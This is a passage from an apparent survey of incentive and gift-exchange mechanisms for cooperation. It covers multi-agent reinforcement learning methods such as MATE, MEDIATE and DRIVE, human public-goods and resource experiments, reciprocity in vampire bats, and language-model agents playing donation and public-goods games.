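Two cooperators each gain 2, 1 from the other's token and 1 from the other's reply. A lone defector is doing well and sends its victim a token as thanks. The token does not make up for the victim's loss, so the victim replies with −1, which leaves the defector with −1 and the victim with −2.

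According to *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, cooperation requires a token of at least *P* − *S* and at least a third of *T* − *R*. These thresholds are 1 and one third here, so a token of 1 is only just large enough, and an agent facing a defector is indifferent between cooperating and defecting.

The table assumes that victims recognise exploitation as a change for the worse, but a victim that has come to expect −3 in every round would not. With γ at 0.95, it values its future at −60, so another −3 gives −3 + 0.95 × (−60) + 60 = 0, which passes the check. It would then accept its exploiter's token and reply with a reward, at least until the tokens raised its expectations.

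### Results with free tokens

Phan and colleagues ran each method 20 times. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, MATE, LIO and LOLA reached the highest joint reward, while agents that gave zero-sum gifts or gifts from a replenishable budget ended in mutual defection.

They also used Coin, a game in which agents of different colours compete for coloured coins. An agent gets 1 for any coin it picks up, but if the coin is another agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. With both two and four agents, MATE groups earned the most and left one another's coins alone most often.

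In Harvest with six agents, most methods did about equally well. With twelve agents, the groups using LIO, gifts or no incentives improved at first, then declined as agents began tagging one another to get the apples. The MATE groups did not decline. *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication* also reports better results with tokens than with gifts. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, its simulated quantum agents cooperated with each other in more than 87 per cent of cases under MATE and defected under zero-sum gifting.

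However, a MATE agent loses nothing by sending a token, whereas an agent that makes a zero-sum gift loses the gift's full value. Phan, Sommer and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Emergent cooperation from mutual acknowledgment exchange in multi-agent reinforcement learning* that tokens add reward to the system and so fundamentally change the game. Two agents that thank each other at every step of Harvest each receive 2 per step, as much as for eating two apples. The comparison therefore does not show how much of MATE's advantage comes from the replies and how much from the added reward.

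If senders had to pay for their tokens, the tokens would be zero-sum gifts, and the problem of giving would return.

### How much a token should be worth

Phan and colleagues tried tokens worth 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4. In four-agent Coin, only tokens worth 1 worked well, and with any other value the group earned less than agents acting at random. When tokens were worth more than 1, one agent often used them to bribe the others to move away and then collected the coins itself.

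Harvest was less sensitive to token size, and tokens from 0.5 to 2 all gave good results. Tokens of 0.25 were too small to compensate agents for leaving apples alone. With tokens of 4, most agents could gain more by rewarding one another for doing nothing than by gathering, and only agents with no neighbour in sight gathered greedily.

Altmann, Winter and colleagues (2024), in *MEDIATE*, let agents work out the value themselves. Each agent starts with a token of 0.1 and adjusts it after every ten episodes. The adjustment is

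0.1 × (relative change in the agent's estimated future reward) × (size of the lowest reward it has ever received).

If an agent's estimate rises from 2 to 3 and its lowest reward so far is −2, its token grows by 0.1 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.1. A token cannot fall below zero.

The agents also need to use equal tokens. In two-agent Coin, pairs cooperated most when both used tokens of 1 or both used tokens of 2, and less when one used 1 and the other 2. When tokens differ, the agent with the larger one influences its partner more than its partner influences it. MEDIATE therefore has the agents calculate their average token without any of them revealing its own. Each agent splits its token into random parts that add up to it, keeps one and sends the rest to its neighbours. Each agent then adds up the parts it holds and shares only that sum. If three agents have tokens of 0.6, 0.9 and 1.5, their sums might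 be 1.0, 1.2 and 0.8, which also total 3, so the average is 1.

In one version, MEDIATE-S, each agent makes its next adjustment from the agreed average, while in the other, MEDIATE-I, it starts from its own earlier token. The table shows the final results, averaged over eight runs:

| | Own coins, two agents, small rewards | Own coins, six agents | Total reward in Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MEDIATE-S** | 93% | 50% | 1,212 |
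| **MEDIATE-I** | 97% | 41% | 1,232 |
| **MATE, token of 1** | 69% | 39% | 1,177 |
| **LIO** | 69% | 17% | 1,192 |
| **Budgeted gifts** | 54% | 16% | 1,232 |
| **Zero-sum gifts** | 50% | 16% | 1,230 |
| **No incentives** | 50% | 16% | 1,220 |

An agent that ignores colour would pick up its own coins 50 per cent of the time with two agents and 17 per cent with six, so gifts made little or no difference in Coin. Adjusting the tokens clearly helped there, especially when the environment's rewards were small. In Harvest, MEDIATE did about as well as agents without incentives, and MATE did slightly worse. The Harvest results are therefore no evidence that MEDIATE's tokens are needed, although Altmann and colleagues describe MEDIATE as one of the best methods there.

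A self-interested agent might not report its token honestly. If one of six agents overstated its token by 3, the average would rise by 0.5, and the procedure that protects the agents' privacy would also hide which agent had done it. Altmann and colleagues recommend further tests with adversaries.

### Rewards that change during training

A fixed token can become too small if the rewards around it grow. Suppose every payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma above is tripled. An agent that cooperates with a defector now gets −9 plus a token of 1, for a total of −8, while mutual defection gives −6. A token of 1 therefore no longer makes it worthwhile to cooperate with a defector.

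*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* proposes DRIVE (Dynamic Reward Incentives for Variable Exchange), in which agents correct for differences between their rewards. An agent that is doing at least as well as it expected sends its latest reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour subtracts this number from its own average reward in the current stretch of training and sends back the difference. The first agent adds the difference to its reward and the neighbour subtracts it, so a negative difference moves reward from the first agent to the neighbour. When an agent has several neighbours, it uses only the lowest difference.

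If A always defects and B always cooperates, A sends 0 and B replies with its average, −3. The correction swaps their payoffs, leaving A with −3 and B with 0. Cooperation is now dominant, because cooperating gives *R* instead of *S* against a cooperator and *T* instead of *P* against a defector. The result still holds if every payoff is multiplied by the same positive number or raised by the same amount.

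The full swap applies to an agent that keeps defecting. If both agents instead cooperate for 99 rounds and A defects in the hundredth, B's average falls to −1.02. A therefore ends the round with −1.02 and loses only 0.02 compared with the −1 it would have had by cooperating. The designers used the neighbour's average so that one lucky or unlucky step would not cause a large transfer.

In tests, cooperation under DRIVE held up when rewards grew steadily, shrank or rose in steps. When rewards oscillated, cooperation dipped as they briefly fell close to zero, then recovered. MATE with tokens of 1 sustained cooperation only under steady growth, and only in twelve-agent Harvest. In some other cases it did worse than learning without incentives. When rewards did not change, the two methods performed similarly, with DRIVE slightly ahead in four-agent Coin and MATE slightly ahead in Harvest.

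In all these tests, every agent's reward changed in the same way. DRIVE compares rewards directly, so it could misjudge agents whose rewards are on different scales. If A got 10 for each apple and B got 1, A would appear to be exploiting B even if both took equally few apples.

### Agents that care about others' reward

Designers can also leave out the messages and change what an agent values. The simplest change is altruism, in which the agent adds a fraction *w* of its partner's reward to its own. In the same Prisoner's Dilemma, an altruist facing a cooperator gets −1 − *w* by cooperating and −3*w* by defecting, so it prefers to cooperate if *w* is above one half. The same threshold applies against a defector, so an altruist with *w* above one half cooperates whatever its partner does.

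Inequity aversion instead penalizes an agent for unequal rewards. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* describes an agent that subtracts α times the gap from its reward when it has less than its partner, and β times the gap when it has more. With the researchers' values of α = 5 and β = 0.05, a lone defector's payoff of 0 becomes −0.15, which is still better than the −1 from mutual cooperation. A lone cooperator's payoff of −3 becomes −18. Defection remains dominant, which may explain why inequity-averse agents failed to cooperate in the researchers' Prisoner's Dilemma.

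If β were more than one third, an inequity-averse agent would prefer to cooperate with a cooperator. It would still defect against a defector, because cooperating would leave it worse off and behind the defector. The dilemma would then become a kind of Stag Hunt, in which mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria.

An agent cannot drop a preference that its designer has fixed, but a self-interested designer could choose a different one. Suppose that two designers each pick what their agent values and care only about the reward it earns from the environment. The table gives the first agent's reward, where "fair" means inequity-averse with β above one third:

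| | Partner is selfish | Partner is altruistic | Partner is fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Selfish** | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| **Altruistic** | −3 | −1 | −1 |
| **Fair** | −2 | −1 | −1 or −2 |

A designer who expects an altruistic partner does best with a selfish agent, so unconditional altruism moves the free-riding problem from the agents to their designers. A selfish agent gains nothing from a fair partner, however, because that partner learns to defect too. Two fair agents are a stable choice only if they reach mutual cooperation. If they defect on each other, either designer can raise their reward from −2 to −1 by switching to an altruistic agent. But a fair agent has to know what its partner earns.

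*Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* proposes LASE, a method that sets each gift by an estimate of how the other agent's actions have affected the giver. Suppose agent A expects a reward of 3 if B leaves an apple and 1 if B eats it, and B usually does each half of the time. A's average expectation is 2, so leaving the apple is worth 1 more to A than B's usual behaviour. For an agent whose actions make no difference to A, the estimate is zero.

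An accurate estimate would solve one problem with Lupu and Precup's gifting beam, which is that it rewards everyone in range. But a self-interested agent would still have no reason to send the gift unless B will respond to a missing gift or learn from it.

### When one agent leaves the rule

Phan and colleagues came closest to testing stability when they made one MATE agent break the rule in three ways. In the first, the agent took no part in the exchange and learned only from the environment's reward. In the second, it sent no tokens but still received them and replied. In the third, it sent tokens as usual but ignored the replies. All three protect the agent from penalties, because other agents can penalise it only by replying to its tokens.

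How this changes the agent's incentives can be worked out for the Prisoner's Dilemma with tokens of 1. The table shows the payoffs from which it learns when its partner follows the rule and cooperates:

| | Cooperates | Defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Follows the rule** | 1 | −1 |
| **Takes no part** | −1 | 0 |
| **Sends no tokens** | 0 | 0 |
| **Ignores replies** | 0 | 0 |

An agent that values tokens as much as other reward has no reason to leave, because following the rule and cooperating gives it the highest payoff. An agent that values only the environment's reward gets −1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, so the incentive to stay comes from the free tokens.

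The simulations used larger groups, with four agents in Coin and twelve in Harvest. In Coin, when one agent broke the rule, the group did worse than when all four followed it, but still better than agents without incentives. Cooperation fell most when that agent took no part and least when it only ignored replies. This fits the table, in which only an agent that takes no part strictly prefers to defect. An agent that ignores replies also still rewards the others with its tokens. In Harvest, when one agent broke the rule, the group did as well as when all twelve followed it.

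Phan and colleagues conclude that MATE suits settings in which single agents may malfunction or act selfishly. Their results support the claim that a group can survive one such agent. They measured how well the group did, but not whether the agent that broke the rule earned more than it would have by following it. In Harvest, one would also expect an unchanged group total if a single free-rider benefited from the restraint of the eleven others.

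A defector can gain even when the group's total falls. In two-agent Coin, suppose that one of the agents picks up a coin at every step and that each wins half of the coins both go for. If each takes only its own colour, both average 0.5 per step. If one takes any coin while the other still takes only its own colour, the first averages 0.75 and the other −0.25, so the total falls from 1 to 0.5.

The researchers also decided in advance which agent would break the rule, and how. None of the three versions sent tokens while ignoring the ones it received, which may be the most dangerous way to break the rule. Suppose tokens are worth 2 and such an agent defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma but sends its partner a token for cooperating. The partner gets −3 + 2 = −1, which is better than the −2 from mutual defection, so it goes on cooperating. The defector gets 0 from the environment in every round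 and loses nothing by sending tokens. The bribery in Coin shows that agents can learn to do something similar even when they follow the rule.

Phan and colleagues also made messages fail at random. MATE did well in Harvest when up to 40 per cent of messages failed, but cooperation in four-agent Coin had already fallen at 10 per cent. Random failures affect everyone and agents cannot time them to their own advantage, so these tests provide little evidence about deliberate free-riding.

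*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* examines what happens when agents do not comply with DRIVE. A defector that sends no request gets no reply, so it keeps the full payoff *T* while its victim is left with *S*. The researchers argue that the defector has no stable advantage because it gives up the benefits of the exchange. But two agents that normally cooperate have little to give up, since equal rewards lead to corrections of zero. If the partner's policy is fixed, an agent raises its reward from −1 to 0 by defecting and sending no request. If the partner keeps learning, it will probably start to defect too, leaving the first agent with −2.

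This problem remains in larger groups. One honest neighbour is enough to penalise a defector that reports its reward, even if all the defector's other neighbours stay silent. But the researchers concede that no scheme based on self-reported signals can punish an agent that always defects and never sends a request, because its neighbours have nothing to respond to.

The DRIVE paper also lists false replies as a weakness. If the corrections were real transfers between two agents, an agent that understated its average by 1 would take 1 from its partner and keep it. DRIVE would then reward the agents that lied most, unless someone could check what each agent had earned.

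A direct test of stability would replace one agent in a group trained under one of these rules with a new learner. The new agent could send or withhold messages, report falsely, and ignore what it received, and the researchers would record only its own apples or coins. They would have to run the test both with the other agents' policies fixed and with those agents still learning, because the results can differ. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that stays in MATE and cooperates gets −1. If it leaves MATE altogether, it gets 0 against a fixed cooperator but −2 once its partner has learned to defect.

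## Experiments with people and observations of animals

Participants in a laboratory experiment take home the money they earn and can stop giving whenever they like. They aren't programmed to follow an exchange rule, so economists can see whether people go on giving when they could keep the reward.

### Two kinds of gift in a shared resource

Vyrastekova and van Soest (2008), in *On the (in)effectiveness of rewards in sustaining cooperation*, compared zero-sum gifts with gifts worth three times what the giver lost. Eighty students at Tilburg University played in groups of five. In each round, everyone divided 13 units of effort between a shared resource and an outside activity with a fixed wage. The more the group put into the resource, the less each unit earned there. A player who put in *x* units, when the group's total was *X*, earned

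6.5 + *x*(9 − 0.15*X*).

The group earns the most when everyone puts in 6 units. The symmetric equilibrium is for everyone to put in 10. The table gives one player's points per round:

| | Others put in 6 each | Others put in 10 each |
|---|---|---|
| **Puts in 6** | 33.5 | 19.1 |
| **Puts in 10** | 45.5 | 21.5 |
| **Puts in 13** | 51.4 | 20.2 |

The groups played 15 rounds without gifts, then 15 rounds with them. In the later rounds, players first saw how much each member of their group had extracted. Each then received 12 tokens, which they could keep for 1 point each or send to anyone in the group. A token was worth 1 point to its recipient in half of the groups and 3 points in the other half. Each token sent therefore lowered the giver's earnings by 1 point, unlike the budgeted gifts in Harvest. The experimenters also reshuffled the players' identity numbers every round, so players couldn't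 track one another between rounds.

Zero-sum gifts did not significantly change extraction (p = 0.674, so chance alone would often produce a difference of this size). Gifts worth 3 points reduced it (p = 0.012). Every group played without gifts first, so practice could have affected the later rounds, but it would have affected both kinds of group. Groups with the more valuable gifts also extracted less than groups with zero-sum gifts (p = 0.003). This difference was absent in the first round with gifts and developed over time.

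The payoffs may explain why the value of a gift mattered. Suppose all five players put in 6 units and each sends 3 tokens to each of the others. A player who instead puts in 13 units gains about 18 points from the resource. If the others then withhold their gifts, that player loses 36 points when a token is worth 3, but only 12 when it is worth 1. Withholding gifts is therefore too weak a penalty when gifts are zero-sum, unless the group concentrates its gifts on fewer people.

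Players earned 86 per cent of the equilibrium payoff from the resource with zero-sum gifts and 121 per cent with net-positive ones. Yet the two conditions achieved almost the same share of the highest possible total, 67 and 65 per cent. The following table converts these percentages into average points per player and round:

| | Token worth 1 | Token worth 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Earned from the resource** | 18.5 | 26.0 |
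| **Earned from tokens** | 12.0 | 19.2 |
| **Total** | 30.5 | 45.2 |
| **Highest possible total** | 45.5 | 69.5 |

People with the more valuable gifts earned about 50% more, but they could have earned far more. Sending a token worth 1 to its recipient doesn't change the group's total, but when the token would be worth 3, keeping it wastes 2 points. The averages imply that these players sent only about 3.6 of their 12 tokens, and this waste offset their better use of the resource.

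### Who gave to whom

In both conditions, people who extracted less than the rest of their group received more gifts. When gifts were zero-sum, these came mainly from people who had extracted a lot, which made the givers' and receivers' earnings more equal. But when gifts were net-positive, people gave most to those who had extracted about as much as they had.

Vyrastekova and van Soest explain this by what players gain from exchanging tokens. Two players who send each other a token each gain 2 points if a token is worth 3, and nothing if it is worth 1. They decide at the same time and won't recognise each other in the next round, so each has to guess who will give. A player who has shown restraint can expect little from someone who has just taken advantage of it, but may expect a token from another restrained player. Heavy extractors miss out on these exchanges, which gives them a reason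 to cut back.

Players' reactions to losing gifts fit this account. People who received fewer tokens than in the round before tended to extract less in the next round when gifts were net-positive, but not when they were zero-sum. The correlation with net-positive gifts was only 0.15, so most of the variation in extraction had other causes.

People thus did not need lasting identities to reward restraint. They only needed to see what each person had just done and be able to aim a gift at one person. In Harvest, an agent cannot aim the gifting beam at a single agent when several are in range. The experiment gives less reason to expect giving to last, since the number of gifts fell over the 15 rounds in both conditions, although more slowly when gifts were worth more.

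### Giving over ten rounds and over fifty

In *The Effect of Rewards and Sanctions in Provision of Public Goods* (2007), Sefton, Shupp and Walker studied zero-sum gifts among students at Indiana University. Groups of four played ten rounds without gifts and ten with them. In each round, a player could keep a token for 10 cents or put it into a group account, which paid 5 cents to each member. Players then saw what the others had contributed, in an order that changed every round, and in the gift rounds could give away up to six additional tokens worth 10 cents each.

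In the first round with gifts, players gave away 41 per cent of these tokens. In the last round, they gave away 3 per cent, and in seven of the nine groups nobody gave anything. Contributions to the group account averaged 59 per cent over the ten rounds, compared with 43 per cent in groups that never had gifts. But they fell sharply in the last few rounds and ended at 20 per cent, below the 31 per cent in the groups without gifts. With only nine groups in each condition, this final gap could easily be due to chance. Three more groups had 20 rounds with gifts instead of ten, and nobody in them gave anything in the last round.

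Sefton and colleagues estimate that each token a player received raised that player's contribution in the next round by about one token. At that rate, a giver loses 10 cents on the gift and gets back 5 from the recipient's extra contribution. The recipient gains 10 cents from the gift and loses 5 by contributing. The other two members gain 5 cents each without doing anything. The group gains 10 cents in total, but the giver ends up worse off and is the only member who does.

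This is second-order free-riding. If the recipient's extra contribution lasted for two rounds, the giver would break even, but the other two would still do better by leaving the gift to someone else. The people who gave most were those who already contributed most, so the same people bore both costs. In Vyrastekova and van Soest's zero-sum groups, by contrast, heavy extractors did more of the giving, but the link between the extraction gap and giving was very weak (a correlation of 0.06), and the games were different.

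Sefton and colleagues also tested penalties, in which a player gave up 10 cents to take 10 cents from another. Use of these fell as well, from 31 to 16 per cent of the available tokens, but contributions held up. A penalty that works as a threat doesn't have to be carried out, whereas people who expect a reward for cooperating have to receive it each time, so a system of rewards costs more as more people cooperate.

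Giving can nevertheless grow. In *Positive interactions promote public cooperation*, Rand, Dreber and colleagues (2009) had 192 people at Harvard play in groups of four for 50 rounds. Participants knew they would stay with the same three people, could recognise them from round to round, and did not know when the game would end. In each round, everyone received 20 units and decided how much to contribute to a pool, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. In one condition, each player could then reward any of the others, losing 4 units for each reward while the recipient gained 12.

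People used rewards more over the 50 rounds and contributions stayed high, while contributions fell in groups without a second stage. Penalties sustained contributions just as well, but groups with rewards earned more because every reward added 8 units to the total. In a further condition with both options, groups more inclined to reward average or high contributors contributed more, but being more inclined to punish low contributors made no difference.

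Here too, a free-rider could lose more than they saved. Contributing all 20 units returns 8 to the contributor, so a player who contributes nothing saves 12, the value of one reward. Losing the rewards of all three partners would cost that player 36. A reward is worth three times as much to the recipient as it costs the giver, so two partners can keep exchanging rewards if their discount factor is at least one third.

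Rand and colleagues attribute the difference from earlier experiments to lasting identities, which let people return favours and hold grudges. But their rewards were worth three times as much as Sefton and colleagues', and their game had no known last round. In Vyrastekova and van Soest's experiment, net-positive gifts had the same 3-to-1 ratio, yet giving declined when the experimenters reshuffled identities, so a favourable ratio doesn't seem to be enough to make giving last. It is still unclear from these three experiments whether the decisive addition was lasting identities or the lack of a known last round.

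### When people can return a gift

Giving may last without protecting the shared resource. In *Carrots without Bite*, Stoop, van Soest and Vyrastekova (2011) repeated the resource game with the same payoffs and with tokens worth 3 points, but let players recognise one another from round to round. Eleven groups had one chance to give per round. Another ten had two, so a player could return a gift immediately.

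In both, players started by sending between half and two thirds of their tokens, and sent more as the game went on. In the groups with two chances, players gave close to the maximum of 12 tokens in the first stage. However, players extracted no less than in the 15 rounds without gifts.

The players had formed trading pairs. In the first round, people gave slightly less to those who had extracted more than average. In the later rounds that Stoop and colleagues analysed for the groups with two chances, extraction had no detectable effect on whom people gave to. By the tenth round, each token a player had received from somebody in the previous stage was associated with about 0.94 of a token given in return. Almost half of these exchanges lasted at least 10 of the 15 rounds, and all but one player took part in at least one that long.

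A player could try to use such a partnership to enforce restraint by withholding the gift when the partner extracts too much. Two players who send each other all 12 tokens in one stage end up with 36 points each instead of 12, so a player who withholds the gift risks losing 24 points if the partner responds in kind. If the threat works and the partner cuts back from 10 units to 6, a player who puts in 10 units gains 6 points per round. It would take four rounds of restraint to make up for one round without trade, and the other three members of the group would benefit without having risked anything.

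The partner would lose only 2.4 points per round by cutting back while everyone else put in 10, so a credible threat to end the exchange would have been more than enough to make cutting back worthwhile. Groups could in principle have linked giving to restraint, but instead each pair's exchange was independent of the resource. In the terms of the earlier theory, conditional giving survived, but it depended on a returned gift rather than on restraint.

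Stoop and colleagues suggest that this happened because one reliable partner was enough. A player could send all 12 tokens to the same person and get 12 back. In Rand and colleagues' experiment, a player could send each person only one reward per round, so anyone who wanted the full benefit had to stay on good terms with all three other players. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments also used different games, and neither varied the limit on gifts while keeping everything else the same.

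Stoop and colleagues ran another eleven groups with two chances to give per round and new identity numbers each round. These players sent about half as many tokens as players with lasting identities. Almost half of them extracted the same amount in at least 12 of the 15 rounds, compared with about a third in groups with lasting identities. Players who repeated their extraction level from the round before tended to receive more gifts, and more still if that level was low. The researchers conclude that people were using their extraction levels to identify themselves. Learning agents that look alike might identify themselves by always moving in a distinctive way, though they would have to discover the signal and its meaning together.

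In earlier experiments, rewards had worked better in public-goods games, where people contribute to a pool, than in games about a shared resource. Stoop, van Soest and Vyrastekova (2018), in *Rewards and cooperation in social dilemma games*, suspected that this was because a player in a resource game can undo someone else's restraint by taking what that person has left. They tested this with a public-goods game in which players could also take from the pool. Rewards sustained cooperation in the ordinary version but were much less effective when players could take from the pool.

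Harvest has the same weakness, since any agent can eat an apple that another has spared.

### The average effect of rewards

*Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation* (Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange, 2011) combined the results of many experiments, including 33 measurements of the effect of rewards. Rewards raised cooperation by an average of 0.51 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.31 to 0.70), which psychologists usually regard as a medium-sized effect. Penalties raised it by an average of 0.70 standard deviations, but the difference was not statistically significant.

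The average hides large differences:

| Type of experiment | Effect of rewards on cooperation |
|---|---|
| **Played once** | 0.16 |
| **Repeated** | 0.81 |
| **Rewards free to provide** | 0.32 |
| **Rewards costly to provide** | 0.97 |

The effect in games played once was too small to distinguish from zero. This difference from repeated games would be expected if people cooperate partly to earn future rewards, but the experiments also differed in other ways.

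More surprisingly, rewards worked better when they were costly to provide. Balliet and colleagues propose that when people see someone give something up to reward others, they conclude that this person cares about the group, and respond to that motive as well as to the money. The experiments they combined did not test this explanation directly. Only eight of the effect sizes in that comparison were for costly rewards, and two of those, from the same paper on resource dilemmas, were around 2, far above the rest.

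In most of the reward experiments in the meta-analysis, the experimenter or a central authority provided the rewards, so participants also had no opportunity to stop giving. Rewards from other participants had an average effect of 0.52, based on seven effects. The classification is uncertain, because the list of studies places Rand and colleagues' experiment among those with central rewards, although its participants rewarded one another.

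Balliet and colleagues compared penalties by how much the target lost for each unit the punisher paid, but did not make the equivalent comparison for rewards, so their results cannot show whether zero-sum and net-positive gifts have different effects. They also measured how much people cooperated when rewards were available, but not whether people kept giving them.

### What people bring with them

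Participants in Sefton and colleagues' game began by giving away two fifths of their tokens, although a purely self-interested player would give nothing in the last round and, by backward induction, nothing in any earlier round. Vyrastekova and van Soest mention altruism, a wish to repay good conduct and a dislike of unequal earnings as possible reasons for giving. Stoop and colleagues cite earlier tests in which only about 30 per cent of people behaved as if they cared solely about their own earnings.

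Because of these motives, people start with an advantage over Harvest agents. From the first round, people give many of their gifts to those who have cooperated, so others can quickly see that cooperation attracts gifts. An untrained agent gives at random, so its neighbours can't learn from its gifts that restraint is worthwhile. People also read the instructions before they play and can work out from a table of payoffs that an exchange would benefit both sides. In Stoop and colleagues' experiment, pairs formed within a few rounds, whereas Lupu and Precup's agents needed thousands of episodes to learn the game.

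Motives may also matter to recipients. If Balliet and colleagues are right, a person responds more strongly to a gift that was a sacrifice for the giver. But a reward of 1 has the same effect on a standard learning agent's learning whether the sender lost 1 or drew on an allowance it could not otherwise have used.

The payoffs work the same way for programs as for people. If each giver recovers only half of what a gift costs, giving is a loss for a program as much as for a student, and a free-rider loses little when a trading partner leaves if it can find another. The failures are therefore more informative than the successes. People stopped making zero-sum gifts even though many had reasons to give beyond their own earnings, so self-interested agents would probably find such giving at least as hard to sustain under the same rules. When people do keep giving, as in Rand and colleagues' experiment,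 their social preferences may have been needed to get it started, and agents without those preferences might never reach that point.

### Reciprocity among animals

Vampire bats feed hungry companions, and these gifts are net-positive, like the tokens worth 3 points. Carter and Wilkinson (2013), in *Food sharing in vampire bats*, kept individual captive bats from feeding and recorded which of the others fed them. The amount of food a bat had received from another was a better predictor of how much it gave that bat than kinship was.

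Reciprocity would produce this pattern, but so would stable friendships in which two bats feed each other without keeping track of who gave last. To tell these apart, researchers would have to stop one bat from helping and see whether its partner then gave it less.

Stevens and Hauser (2004), in *Why Be Nice?*, argue that reciprocity is rare among animals because it requires mental abilities that many species lack. An animal has to wait for a delayed return and remember what each partner did. Steep discounting alone can push δ below *c*/*b*.

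Designers can change both of these limits in a learning agent, since they choose its discount factor and can give it a record of past partners. The rarity of reciprocity among animals is therefore weak evidence about patient agents with good memories, but it fits the agents in Harvest, which had no such record.

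## Tests of language-model agents that can give or withhold

Agents built on language models can read the rules of a game before they play, as people can. In the experiments below, an existing model receives a prompt that describes the game and the play so far, and replies with a decision. The researchers do not train the model on the game, so an agent can change its behaviour only in response to new text in its prompt.

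### Strategies passed on through ten generations

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, gave 12 agents 10 units each and told them to end up with as many as possible. In each of 12 rounds, the agents paired off and one agent in each pair decided how much to give the other. The recipient got twice what the giver lost, so each gift raised the group's total. No two agents met twice, and no agent knew when the game would end. The giver saw what share of its own units the recipient had last given away, what share the recipient of that gift had given before that, and so on for up to three steps.

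Each agent wrote a strategy before playing. After play, the richer half survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. This went on for ten generations, so strategies could evolve while the underlying model stayed the same.

The agents' average final wealth rose over the generations with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, changed little with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and fell slightly with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Newer models have superseded all three, so the ranking is only of historical interest. Even Claude's groups learned to give in only three of five runs. In those three, the first generation gave away 50 to 54 per cent of its units on average, compared with 44 and 47 per cent in the other two.

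The growth in giving may partly reflect a bias in the model. In Claude's best run, new agents often gave more than the survivors whose strategies they had read, while new GPT-4o agents often gave less. The pattern also stayed the same when recipients got 1.5 or 3 times what the giver lost, although the multiplier affects how patient an agent must be to benefit from giving.

In another version, agents could also spend units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Groups of Claude agents became richer with this option, although they used it in only 0.06 per cent of encounters (about four in 7,200). The threat of punishment alone may have made them richer, but the improvement could also be chance, because there were five runs and their results varied widely. Gemini's agents punished in 14 per cent of encounters and became much poorer.

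### Free-riding by reasoning models

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary chat models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Seven agents played a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, each agent joined one of two groups and contributed up to 20 tokens to that group's pool. The researchers multiplied each pool by 1.6 and divided it equally among the group's members.

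In one of the groups, members then saw what the others had contributed and could spend up to 20 more tokens on rewards or punishments, keeping any they did not spend. A reward transferred 1 token from the giver to the recipient. A punishment used up 1 of the punisher's tokens and took 3 from the target. Agents also saw past contributions, but everyone's identity number changed each round, so nobody could build up a reputation. The prompts did not tell the agents what to aim for.

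| Model | Average contribution (out of 20) | Contributions of 5 or less |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.3-70B (chat)** | 18.7 | 0% |
| **GPT-4o (chat)** | 13.7 | 0% |
| **o1-mini (reasoning)** | 5.4 | 69% |
| **o1-preview (reasoning, one run)** | 9.2 | 51% |
| **o3-mini, low effort (reasoning)** | 9.3 | 7% |
| **o3-mini, medium effort (reasoning)** | 11.1 | 0% |

The o1 models often free-rode, and o1-mini's stated reason was that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff. This is correct for a single round without sanctions, because a token contributed in a group of seven returns only 0.23 to the contributor. But o3-mini at low and medium effort kept contributing about half of its tokens whatever happened, which looks more like a fixed rule than a best response.

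Calculated self-interest doesn't easily explain the chat models' generosity either. If all seven agents are in the group with sanctions and the others contribute everything, an agent that contributes nothing saves about 15 tokens. The other six could take away 18 tokens by each spending one on punishment, but GPT-4o's agents never punished anyone. To deter free-riding through zero-sum gifts alone, they would have had to withhold gifts worth more than 15 tokens from the free-rider.

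Punishment may not help language-model agents even when they use it, although people usually contribute more when others can punish them. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested twelve small models in several classic games. In a public goods game with four agents, the option to punish lowered final contributions in four of the nine models for which he could make the comparison. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) also found slightly lower contributions with punishment at every model size tested. In that study, agents that contributed more tended to be punished more.

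Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues checked their results by varying the multiplier from 1.2 to 2.5. Llama still contributed nearly everything and o1-mini still contributed little. But even at 2.5, a token contributed in a group of seven returns only 0.36 to the contributor, so in a single round an agent still earns more by keeping it. An agent that calculates its best response would therefore behave the same as one with a fixed habit of keeping. Telling them apart requires a game in which giving sometimes, but not always, earns more than keeping.

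### Changing whether giving pays

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison using the repeated donation game, in which a gift adds more to the recipient's reward than it takes from the donor's. The prompts told agents to maximise their own long-term reward, and no two agents met twice. In some versions, only the two agents in a pair knew whether the donor had given. In others, the recipient could also send everyone a message praising or criticising the donor. The agents kept a record of their experiences and reflected on it after each round, but their underlying models did not change.

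Zhu and colleagues show that giving can be an equilibrium in their game only with such gossip, no known last round and a discount factor of at least the familiar *c*/*b*. The table shows how often agents gave when the game had no known end:

| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o Mini (chat)** | 36% | 99% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (chat)** | 8% | 60% |
| **Llama 4 Maverick (chat)** | 0% | 94% |
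| **DeepSeek-V3.1 (chat)** | 0% | 94% |
| **DeepSeek-V3.1 (reasoning)** | 0% | 100% |
| **o4-mini (reasoning)** | 0% | 98% |
| **Kimi-K2 (reasoning)** | 0% | 73% |
| **Qwen3-235B (reasoning)** | 0% | 69% |

The reasoning models usually gave when agents could gossip and never gave when they couldn't, so they did not free-ride in general. Qwen3's five runs varied so much that most must have ended close to either universal giving or universal refusal. This might be expected, since both are equilibria of the game.

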